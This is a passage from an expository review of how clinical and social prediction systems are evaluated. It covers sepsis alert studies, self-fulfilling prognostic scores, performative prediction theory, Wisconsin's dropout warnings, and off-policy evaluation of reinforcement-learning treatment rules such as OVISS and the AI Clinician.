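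The model's measured accuracy also depends on which scores are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the revised model silently on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system, without retraining it on local records. They first used the common method of giving each patient a single score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86. They then checked at each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, and averaged the results. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

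The single-score method selects a score based on when sepsis later occurred, which nobody can do at the bedside. It also ignores false alarms that came long before the onset. Most people without sepsis left within hours, so they had little time to receive a high score, the reverse of Kamran's cohort. The hourly method compares patients at the same point in their stay, so it gives the model no credit for scores that are higher soon after arrival, when most sepsis appears. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within twelve hours.

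All three studies of the revised model use Sepsis-3, which counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order both a culture and antibiotics. Whatever the cutoff, if the model flagged a patient whose sepsis doctors never recognized, the studies would record a false alarm. The tests therefore show that the revised model can anticipate doctors' suspicions by some hours, which is useful, but they can't show whether it finds the patients doctors miss altogether.

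### Whether alerts help patients

An alert could also help by speeding up treatment for patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, so a poor AUROC before the first order does not prove that a system is useless. The evidence on the original Epic model is mixed. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, cite a small randomized trial at one center in which patients in the Epic score group had more days alive and out of hospital. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%, but they warn that the researchers identified patients through billing codes and may have included more mild cases once staff were paying attention to sepsis.

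Boussina and colleagues studied COMPOSER, a neural network whose alerts go to nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before its launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after. Hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5%. A statistical model of the earlier trend, adjusted for severity and other factors, projected 11.4% without COMPOSER, with a 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.0%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points amounts to about 22 fewer deaths than projected. After the launch, 53.4% of patients received the full set of recommended early care, compared with a projected 48.4%.

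Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the raw fall was 0.8 points. More than half of the estimated benefit depends on the projection that mortality would otherwise have risen. The study had no comparison hospital over the same months, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites. It also used Sepsis-3, so if alerts led doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for milder cases, average mortality could have fallen without anyone being saved. The number of sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but the later period ran from December to April, when infections are common, and recorded severity at onset was about the same as before.

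Boussina and colleagues point to faster antibiotics as a likely mechanism. Patients got them sooner when the nurse answered an alert by choosing "Will Notify MD Immediately". But nurses presumably chose that answer for the patients who worried them most, who might have got antibiotics quickly anyway. Another answer was that sepsis treatment or tests were already in progress, so COMPOSER sometimes alerted staff after they had acted. COMPOSER's inputs include medications, according to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*.

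In May 2026 Bayesian Health announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its continuous sepsis monitor. *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, published by Health IT Outcomes, calls it the first cleared product to flag sepsis before a clinician suspects it; other cleared products require that suspicion first. The company cites a 2022 study of 764,707 encounters at five hospitals, in which the system detected 82% of sepsis cases and gave 5.7 hours of lead time. Neither figure covers only the period before clinicians' first order. The study also found that patients were 18% less likely to die if clinicians acted on the alert in time. The study was not randomized, and clinicians decided which alerts to act on. They may have responded fastest when the diagnosis was clear, leaving the complicated cases, which can be deadlier,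 in the comparison group.

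## Prognostic scores: predictions that change the treatment they were learned from

Hospitals use sepsis alerts to get patients treated sooner, but doctors also use predictions to decide when to withhold treatment. Cancer treatment can be so harsh that a patient who will die soon regardless may be better off without it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of small cell lung cancer, where prognostic scores such as the Manchester score help doctors avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Doctors may also reserve scarce treatments, such as ventilators in a pandemic, for patients who are likely to do well.

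A score learned from old records describes how patients fared with the treatment they got at the time. If doctors then stop treating patients with poor scores, those patients may die sooner, and the new records will seem to confirm the score. This is one form of performative prediction, in which people act on a prediction and thereby change the outcome it predicts.

### How a harmful score can pass an accuracy check

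van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a cancer center that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy, which does not aim to cure. Researchers train a model on the center's records to predict six-month survival from how fast each tumor was growing. The center then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, on the grounds that they will live long enough to justify the side effects. Those are the patients with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

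Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the center has 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumors and 1,000 with fast-growing tumors, and used to give all of them radiotherapy. With radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumors and 50% of those with fast-growing tumors survive six months. Without it, survival stays at 70% for slow-growing tumors but falls to 30% for fast-growing ones. When the center follows the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumors, 200 more patients die within six months. Yet the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Anyone who monitored only the AUROC would think the model had improved.

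The formal result covers a deliberately simple setting, with two groups of patients, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. Before the model arrives, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold, so treatment changes for exactly one group. The model is harmful if that group then does worse, which happens if it loses a treatment that was helping or gains one that hurts. The model is self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises. For a treatment that helps both groups, there are four cases:

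| Whom doctors treat under the model | What changes | AUROC | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | The poor-prognosis group loses treatment | Rises | Harm |
| Those with a good prognosis | The good-prognosis group gains treatment | Rises | Benefit |
| Those at high risk | The low-risk group loses treatment | Falls | Harm |
| Those at high risk | The high-risk group gains treatment | Falls | Benefit |

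A change in AUROC can't distinguish harm from benefit unless one also knows what doctors did before. Its direction depends only on whom the doctors choose to treat, not on whether the model adds or removes treatment, which alone determines whether patients benefit. For example, a program that gives cholesterol-lowering drugs to high-risk people can lower the AUROC by preventing heart attacks that the model predicted, and a hospital that judged the program by its AUROC might shut it down.

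These conditions do not include the model's accuracy on old records, so even a successful test at other hospitals does not rule out harm. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, some harmful models raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even though treatment effects were not extreme and did not differ greatly between the groups.

Doctors rarely follow a policy as uniform as "treat everyone", and the proof does not cover mixed practice. In the earlier two-group example, doctors treated some patients in each group. That hospital would have had a warning, because its predictor's AUROC would have fallen from 0.53 to 0.29 as the patients it ranked as safer began to die more often.

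### What calibration can and cannot reveal

A calibration check would detect the error in the radiotherapy model, which predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors when only 30% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if each group's treatment stayed the same or the change did not affect the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

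That conclusion is too strong for scores whose purpose is to avoid futile treatment. Suppose the center had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumors. Their survival would have stayed at 70% and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 1,000 patients would have avoided the side effects. The theorem leaves out this benefit because it covers only the outcome the model predicts.

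In the same simple setting, the direction of a calibration error distinguishes harm from benefit better than the AUROC does. The change in treatment hurt patients if fewer survive than the model predicted, and helped them if more survive. In a real hospital, new drugs or a different mix of patients could produce the same errors. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a trial that randomizes which caregivers can see the model. They note that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency calls for monitoring after release, but mostly of predictive performance.

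The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model, which in this case would hide the harm. The radiotherapy model would learn from the new records that 30% of patients with fast-growing tumors survive. It would be calibrated again, the center would go on withholding treatment, and the new records would contain no sign that half of such patients used to survive.

### Where repeated retraining leads

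Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of this process. Let θ stand for a model's parameters. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases and outcomes come from one fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on which model people are acting on, so the theory uses a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from deploying the model θ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

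PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case with its outcome, and ℓ measures the prediction error. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if, on the data produced by its own use, no other model would predict better, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The retrained radiotherapy model is stable because it predicts 30% survival, the center withholds treatment, and 30% survive.

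*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains why stable models are easier to find than optimal ones. A developer can check whether a model is stable just by finding the best model for the data it produced, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every other possible model would perform on the data that each would have produced.

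Neither property implies that patients do well, because the loss measures only prediction error. Suppose that 95% of a group die without treatment and 60% die with it, and that doctors withhold treatment when the predicted risk exceeds 80%. Predictions of 95% and 60% are both stable, since each comes true. With squared error as the loss, the performative risk is about 0.05 for the 95% prediction and 0.24 for the 60% prediction, because nearly certain deaths are easier to predict. The model that predicts 95% is therefore performatively optimal, even though more patients die under it.

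Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose the hospital in the two-group example retrains its predictor after every round and always treats 90% of the group with the higher predicted risk and 10% of the other.

| Round | Predicted risk (high-risk group, ordinary group) | Share of high-risk group treated | Actual mortality (high-risk group, ordinary group) | Deaths per 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
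| Before the model | None | 90% | 7.5%, 9.4% | 169 |
| 1 | 7.5%, 9.4% | 10% | 27.5%, 4.6% | 321 |
| 2 | 27.5%, 4.6% | 90% | 7.5%, 9.4% | 169 |
| 3 | 7.5%, 9.4% | 10% | 27.5%, 4.6% | 321 |

The high-risk group's mortality alternates between 7.5% and 27.5% forever. Although each model is perfectly calibrated on the records it learned from, its prediction for the high-risk group is off by 20 percentage points as soon as the hospital uses it.

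Retraining does settle down if people react mildly enough to the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues express this condition with three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if probability were a pile of earth.
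- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss. A large γ means that error grows quickly as the parameters move away from their best values.
- Smoothness, β, is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, that factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. Retraining can fail to converge if ε reaches γ/β, or if the loss is not strongly convex or not smooth. When reactions are mild and the loss does not change too fast with the data, stable models are also close to optimal ones.

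The high-risk group alone illustrates the condition. With squared error, β and γ are equal, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. Treating one more percentage point of the group lowers its mortality by 0.25 points. If the hospital treats k more points of the group for every point of predicted risk, then ε is 0.25k, and retraining converges when k is less than 4. The hospital's actual rule doesn't meet the condition because a tiny change in predicted risk can switch treatment on or off for 80% of a group.

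Suppose instead that the hospital treats 40% of the group, plus two percentage points for every percentage point of predicted risk. Starting from a prediction of 7.5%, it treats 55% of the group, and 16.3% of the group die. As the hospital keeps retraining, mortality goes to 11.9%, 14.1% and 13.0%, then settles at 13.3%. By then the predictions are accurate, but mortality is almost twice what it was under the doctors' original practice.

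### Correcting for earlier advice

Retraining can also ruin a system that works. If a warning system flags people at high risk and operators then prevent the bad outcome, the new records show those people doing well. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) simulates a system whose alarms prompt a highly effective action. The alarms cut the share of people with the bad outcome from about 50% to 3%. When the model was retrained on the new records in the ordinary way, it underestimated the risk of the people whom the alarms had protected, and that share rose again by about 47 percentage points.

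They call this error performative bias, and define it as the difference between the risk given a person's features when the system is in use and the risk when it is not. More records of features and outcomes cannot remove it, because the same records are compatible with different risks in the system's absence. The log must also contain what the operators did. If the system affects outcomes only through the operators' actions, then a given action in a given situation leads to the same results whether or not the system prompted it. This holds only if there is no unmeasured confounder. Boeken and colleagues can then correct the bias in three steps:

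1. From records made while the system is in use, fit a model of the outcome given the person's features and the action.
2. Find out what operators would do without the system, for instance by asking doctors which treatment they intend to give before showing them the prediction.
3. Use the fitted model to predict the outcome of each intended action, then fit a second model that relates those predictions to the features alone.

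In the two-group example's records from a round with harmful advice, 5% of treated high-risk patients died, and 30% of untreated ones did. If doctors say they would have treated 90% of high-risk patients on their own, the correction gives a risk of 7.5%.

That is the correct risk under the doctors' own practice, but it also misled the hospital. Boeken and colleagues prove that this baseline prediction is the best basis for alarms when operators act only because of the alarm and their action lowers the risk to a known level. Where doctors already treat most of the patients in danger, the first step's separate estimates of risk with and without treatment are more useful.

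The same method can test advice before anyone follows it. One doctor sees the new prediction and records which treatment they would choose, while another, who has not seen it, decides the actual treatment. Combining the first doctor's choices with the outcomes in the old log gives an estimate of the system's effect. In the two-group example, this method would have projected 321 deaths instead of 169. The estimate would depend on the log's 100 untreated high-risk patients, and an unmeasured confounder could distort it. Doctors may also act differently from how they say they would. Still, such a test would be safer than finding out the effect by deploying the system. It would also fill a gap, since a review cited by Boeken and colleagues found hardly any post-release evaluations of AI medical devices that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2020.

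### The trade-off between changing outcomes and learning from them

The more a system changes outcomes, the less we can learn from its records about what would happen without it. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this trade-off in *Performative Learning Theory*. They put an upper limit on how much worse a model could perform on a whole population than on the sample it learned from, when people react to its predictions. The limit grows with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response. Collecting more data normally shrinks the limit toward zero, but here that happens only if the share who react also shrinks toward zero. Repeated retraining on the altered sample can raise the limit further, and exponentially if reactions are strong.

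Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the result with German employment records. Many employment offices predict who will stay unemployed for a long time and offer job training to those at highest risk. Among 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had a change in at least one recorded characteristic within 14 days. The researchers treat these changes as reactions to predictions because records of past predictions are usually unavailable. Under this assumption, with 95% confidence, the model's error in the population exceeds its error in the sample by at most 0.30. The reactions account for 0.29 of that and the limited sample size for 0.01. A guarantee of 0.30 is weak because the error is measured by logarithmic loss, on which a model that gives everyone a 50% chance scores 0.69.

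Even with a loose guarantee, the predictions may not get much worse. The figure of 0.30 applies only when people in the sample react and the rest of the population does not. Rodemann and colleagues derive separate limits for when everyone reacts, which allow for a worst case in which the sample's reactions confirm the predictions while the population's refute them.

The trade-off also concerns predicting outcomes, and people can learn a great deal about the effects of treatment from a change in practice. In the two-group example, the bad advice raised the number of untreated high-risk patients from 100 to 900, which would narrow the 95% confidence interval for their mortality from 21–40% to 27–33%. But the advice would have caused 152 more deaths. Deliberate experiments, such as those on cooling commercial buildings, can seek this kind of information with far less harm.

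### Wisconsin's dropout warnings: measuring the effect of a prediction

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It uses more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size. School counselors mainly use the results to decide which students need attention as they enter ninth grade. People want a warning to turn out wrong, because it should lead to tutoring or counseling that keeps the student in school.

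*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using four cohorts with about 215,000 students. The AUROC was 0.80. Nearly 97% of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high risk.

These figures show that the system ranks students well, but they don't measure whether a warning helps them. To test that, the evaluation used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. Simply comparing students with and without a high-risk label would be misleading, because the label goes to students who are more likely to drop out. The system computes a margin of error for each score, almost always about 0.03. It labels a student high risk if the score plus the margin is below 0.785, low risk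 if the score minus the margin is above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. A student whose score plus margin is 0.784 is almost identical to one at 0.786, but schools are supposed to attend to the first student sooner.

Let u be the score plus the margin, and let H be 1 for students labeled high risk and 0 for those labeled moderate risk. Perdomo and colleagues took students with u within 0.01 of the cutoff and fitted

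Y = a + τ·H + c·(u − 0.785) + d·H·(u − 0.785)

where Y is 1 if the student graduated on time. The terms with c and d allow graduation to rise with the score at a different rate on each side. What remains is τ, the jump at the cutoff, which estimates the effect of the label.

| Change in label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
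| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

An effect of 5 points would be substantial, about the same as the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no benefit as well as a large one, even though the analysis covered only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

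Even a precise estimate would describe only the label's effect near the cutoff. Counselors who work down the ranked list would treat students on both sides of the cutoff alike, so the design would not detect any benefit from using the list this way. But if a school has a fixed number of tutoring places, a student just below the cutoff may get a place that would otherwise have gone to a student just above it. This would appear as a benefit even if the total number of graduates stayed the same.

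Accuracy statistics cannot settle the question either. The AUROC of 0.80 is lower than the 0.86 in early work on the system. A program that helps high-risk students should lower it, but so could many other changes. The scores also understate students' chances of graduating, as they would if warnings worked. However, about 80% of White students with scores around 0.35 graduated, and a label that raises graduation rates by 5 percentage points cannot explain a gap of 45 points.

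Every year the department trains new models on the five most recent cohorts with known graduation outcomes. The model for eighth graders in 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, some of whom already had scores. If schools had helped the scored students graduate, the new model would have rated similar students as low-risk. With an effect of 5 points or less, this bias is probably small compared with the system's other errors.

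Perdomo and colleagues also argue that targeting help using only features of schools and districts would raise graduation rates at least as much as using individual predictions. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

Randomized trials of other systems have had mixed results. Perdomo and colleagues cite a trial in 73 Midwestern schools in which warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but had no detectable effect on the other outcomes measured. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised graduation by 7 percentage points. That trial tested a whole advising program, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed. The paper also describes a trial in which employment caseworkers largely ignored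 a tool that recommended the best program for each job seeker.

### Why the log must include the predictions

Wisconsin kept the scores that schools could see, which made the evaluation possible. A high-risk label could lead to counseling, tutoring or other help, depending on the school. Perdomo and colleagues therefore estimated the label's overall effect and cannot show which kinds of help worked.

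*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies cases in which a prediction affects a person's outcome but not their features. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. If a model is trained only on features and outcomes, without the bank's predictions, what it learns includes the effect of the predictions the bank was using at the time. When the bank switches to a new model, the resulting error grows with the square of the strength of that effect and with the average squared difference between the old and new predictions.

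Recording the predictions is necessary but often not sufficient, because a prediction is usually a fixed function of the features, so people with the same features get the same prediction. Suppose an outcome equals 2x + 3p, where x is a feature and p is the prediction, and the model in use always predicts p = x. Every logged outcome then equals 5x, which is also what the log would contain if the outcome were 5x regardless of the prediction. If a new model predicts p = 2x, the outcome will be 8x in the first case and 5x in the second, but no amount of data from the old model can distinguish the two cases. The log lacks support, meaning that it contains no people with the same features but different predictions.

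Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effect can be recovered:

- The predictions contain some randomness, for instance because an institution adds noise to protect privacy. People with the same features then get different predictions. The log can support conclusions about a new model if its predictions fall within the range that the old one sometimes gave to similar people.
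- The model is more complicated than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. If p = x² in the example above, outcomes equal 2x + 3x², and the curved part reveals the effect of the prediction.
- The predictions come in categories, such as risk labels. Outcomes should change smoothly with the features, so a jump where the label changes reveals the label's effect.

Randomness provides the most convincing evidence, but it may be unacceptable when the stakes are high. A bank would in effect be setting some customers' interest rates by lottery. Relying on a complicated model avoids this but requires an assumption that the log cannot test. In the example, the direct effect of x might itself be curved, in which case the prediction might have no effect at all. Categories made the Wisconsin study possible. They support conclusions about people near a cutoff, but extending those conclusions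 to everyone requires assuming that the label has the same effect whatever a person's features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a deployed model in small steps, so that each new version stays close to what the data can support.

### The European rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses part of this problem for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, which the Act describes as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take appropriate measures against any that remain.

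As adopted in 2024, the Act's rules for the high-risk uses it lists directly, including some in education and employment, were to apply from August 2, 2026. The rules for AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, were to apply from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so the original dates may not hold.

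The rule on feedback loops fits a hospital system that keeps updating itself on the results of its own advice. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that developers retrain once a year and release as a new version. It does not cover a model that stays fixed after release, such as the radiotherapy model, which would have led to the deaths of 200 patients within six months. The Act does separately require providers to monitor high-risk systems in use.

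## Vasopressin in septic shock: judging new advice from old records

The radiotherapy model and the Wisconsin warnings predicted an outcome and left people to decide what to do. Other systems recommend an action. Before anyone follows such advice, its developers need to estimate how patients would fare under it. They usually have only records of patients whom doctors treated under a different policy, so they need off-policy evaluation to make that estimate.

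Much of this work in medicine concerns sepsis. In septic shock, doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. If that is not enough, international guidelines suggest adding a second drug, vasopressin, but they do not fix the dose of norepinephrine at which to add it, so practice varies. One intensive care unit had a protocol to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and not before. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) reports that doctors followed it for 98 of 155 patients (63%), so even a written protocol is a poor guide to the behavior policy.

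### The OVISS rule

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to try to learn a better rule from records for when to start vasopressin. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding the sequence of decisions that earns the most reward over time. The researchers derived the rule from 3,608 patients already on norepinephrine at five California hospitals and held back another 628 for testing. They also tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals, in three datasets.

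They divided each stay into one-hour steps, starting an hour after the onset of shock. A record ended when the patient had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, left intensive care, died, or reached 120 hours. At each step, the rule's inputs are 14 changing features, such as blood pressure, lactate, norepinephrine dose and the SOFA score for organ failure, along with fixed characteristics such as age. Its only output is whether to start vasopressin or wait.

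The reward combines survival with short-term signs of recovery. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a 2025 appraisal on a website that reviews critical care research, lists the points:

- −20 for death, applied in the last hour
- +1 for each hour survived
- +3 if the SOFA score falls over the next six hours
- +1 each if lactate falls, if low blood pressure recovers, or if the norepinephrine dose falls, over the next four to six hours

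A discount factor of 0.99 makes each point worth 1% less for every hour of delay.

The learning algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible. It starts with Q at zero. For each logged hour it adds the reward r that followed to the best value available in the next situation, s′:

r + 0.99 · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the possible actions a′

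It fits a model that predicts these totals from s and a, uses the new model to recompute them, and repeats. The final rule takes the action with the higher Q. Taking the maximum is a weak point, because the highest estimate may be a guess about an action doctors never took in similar situations. As The Bottom Line notes, OVISS had no penalty for choosing such actions.

The resulting rule was much readier than doctors to use vasopressin. In the external datasets:

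| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours from onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Part of the gap between 31% and 87% may come from giving the algorithm control over only one treatment. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes this effect in an algorithm that could only decide when to put patients on a ventilator. It did so noticeably more often than doctors because it had learned to recognize patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could give. The overuse disappeared when the researchers also let it choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs.

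The reward is also flawed. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44, since 44 − 20 = 24. Even with discounting, and counting only the survival and death points, a patient who dies at hour 120 scores about 64, while one who recovers and leaves after a day scores about 21. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, similarly object that small repeated rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death.

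### Reweighting the log

A rule that scores well in its own model might still do badly with patients. Importance sampling tests the rule more directly by giving more weight to patients whom doctors treated as the rule advises, so that the weighted records resemble those the rule could have produced.

Take a single decision first. Let b(a|s) be the probability that doctors choose action a in situation s, π(a|s) the probability under the target policy, and r(s, a) the average outcome. The value of the target policy in situation s is

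V = Σₐ π(a|s) · r(s, a) = Σₐ b(a|s) · [π(a|s) / b(a|s)] · r(s, a)

The second expression multiplies and divides the first by b. This leaves the value unchanged but makes it an average over the actions doctors took, with each outcome multiplied by π/b. Averaging the reweighted outcomes in the log therefore estimates V. The division is possible only if b is above zero for every action the target policy might take, which is the requirement of support.

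In the two-group example from the start, doctors treated 90% of the high-risk group, and the harmful policy treats 10%. Each treated patient gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and each untreated patient a weight of 0.9/0.1, or nine. The 45 deaths among the treated then count as 5, and the 30 among the untreated as 270. That makes 275 deaths per 1,000, the same 27.5% as before. Like the earlier calculation, this assumes no unmeasured confounder.

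The price is a loss of information, because 100 untreated patients now carry 90% of the weight. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted patients who would be about as informative as the reweighted log:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of patient i. If all the weights are equal, this is simply the number of patients. Here it is 123 out of 1,000.

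With a series of decisions, the weights multiply. The probability of a patient's whole history is a product of two kinds of terms: the probability of each action given the patient's condition, and the probability of each new condition given the last condition and action. The second kind describes how the body responds, which does not depend on who chose the treatment, so those terms cancel when we divide the history's probability under the target policy by its probability under the behavior policy. What remains is

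w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] · [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] · … · [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

for a history with T decisions. The cancellation fails if there is an unmeasured confounder.

If the target policy recommends a single action at each step, π is 1 for that action and 0 for every other. A patient's weight therefore falls to zero if the doctor departs from the advice even once. Suppose doctors match the advice with probability 0.2 at each of three steps. The chance of matching all three times is 0.2³, or 0.008, so each patient whose treatment matches throughout gets a weight of 1/0.008 = 125. In a log of 1,000 patients, only about 8 would count toward the estimate. If 3 of the 8 died, the estimated mortality would be 37.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 76%.

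The share of patients whose treatment matches the advice at every step falls quickly as the number of steps grows. Even if doctors agree with the advice 90% of the time, only about a quarter of patients are treated as it recommends for 13 steps in a row.

### Weighted and doubly robust estimates

There is also a nuisance in the arithmetic. Ordinary importance sampling divides the weighted total of outcomes by the number of patients in the log:

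V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is the outcome, or the total reward, for patient i. On average this gives the right answer, but a single estimate can be absurd. If 11 patients happen to match in the three-step example instead of 8, and 9 of them survive, the estimated survival rate is 9 × 125 / 1,000, or 112.5%.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead:

V̂ = Σ wᵢ Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

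This gives 9/11, or 82%. The result cannot fall outside the range of outcomes in the log, and it usually varies much less from sample to sample. But it is biased when few patients match. With one patient in the log, it returns that patient's outcome, which on average reflects the doctors' policy. The bias shrinks as the log grows. OVISS used the weighted form.

Both forms need b, which the log does not contain, so analysts have to estimate it with a model of what doctors do. The model's errors multiply too. If the true chance of a match is 0.2 per step but the model puts it at 0.25, a patient's weight falls from 125 to 64. The weighted form cancels such an error if the error is the same for every patient, but not if the model misjudges some kinds of patients more than others. The Bottom Line criticizes OVISS for not reporting how accurately its model reproduced the doctors' choices.

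An analyst could instead predict outcomes directly with a model q̂(s, a) and average its predictions under the target policy. This uses every patient, but the answer is only as good as the model. The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. For a single decision, it averages over patients

Σₐ π(a|sᵢ) · q̂(sᵢ, a) + [π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / b(aᵢ|sᵢ)] · (rᵢ − q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ))

The first part is the model's prediction under the target policy. The second part corrects that prediction with the model's reweighted errors on the actions doctors took.

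Suppose a model of the high-risk group correctly predicts 5% mortality with treatment but predicts 20% without it, when the truth is 30%. For the policy that treats 10%, the model alone gives 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.5%. The 100 untreated patients have a weight of nine each, and the model's predictions for them are 10 points too low on average, so the correction is 100 × 9 × 10 / 1,000, or 9 points. The total is 27.5%, which is correct. If the outcome model had been correct and the estimate of b wrong, the model's errors would have averaged zero, so the wrong weights would not have biased the result. The method is called "doubly robust" because only one of the two models has to be right.

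For a sequence, the same correction is applied from the last step backwards:

Vₜ = v̂(sₜ) + [π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ)] · (rₜ + γ · Vₜ₊₁ − q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

where v̂ is the model's prediction for the situation under the target policy and γ is the discount factor. An unmeasured confounder defeats the method, because it is missing from both models. The correction also needs patients whose treatment matched the advice. If there are hardly any, the estimate is mostly the model's own opinion of its policy.

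### The AI Clinician and an early warning

OVISS followed earlier attempts, the best known of which is the AI Clinician of 2018. The AI Clinician learned from intensive care records how to adjust intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis. Its developers concluded that the treatments it selected were on average better than those doctors chose.

In the same year Gottesman and colleagues showed how little such evaluations can establish. Their group included Matthieu Komorowski and Aldo Faisal, who also worked on the AI Clinician. They used MIMIC records of 19,275 patients with sepsis, with a decision every four hours among 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses. The only reward came at the end, +100 for survival and −100 for death.

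The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the log had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The log had no record of what happens when doctors do little, so the algorithm rated that untried option above the ones with known bad results.

The recommendations also depended on arbitrary choices. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters to summarize their conditions. When they repeated the clustering with the same data and algorithm but different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

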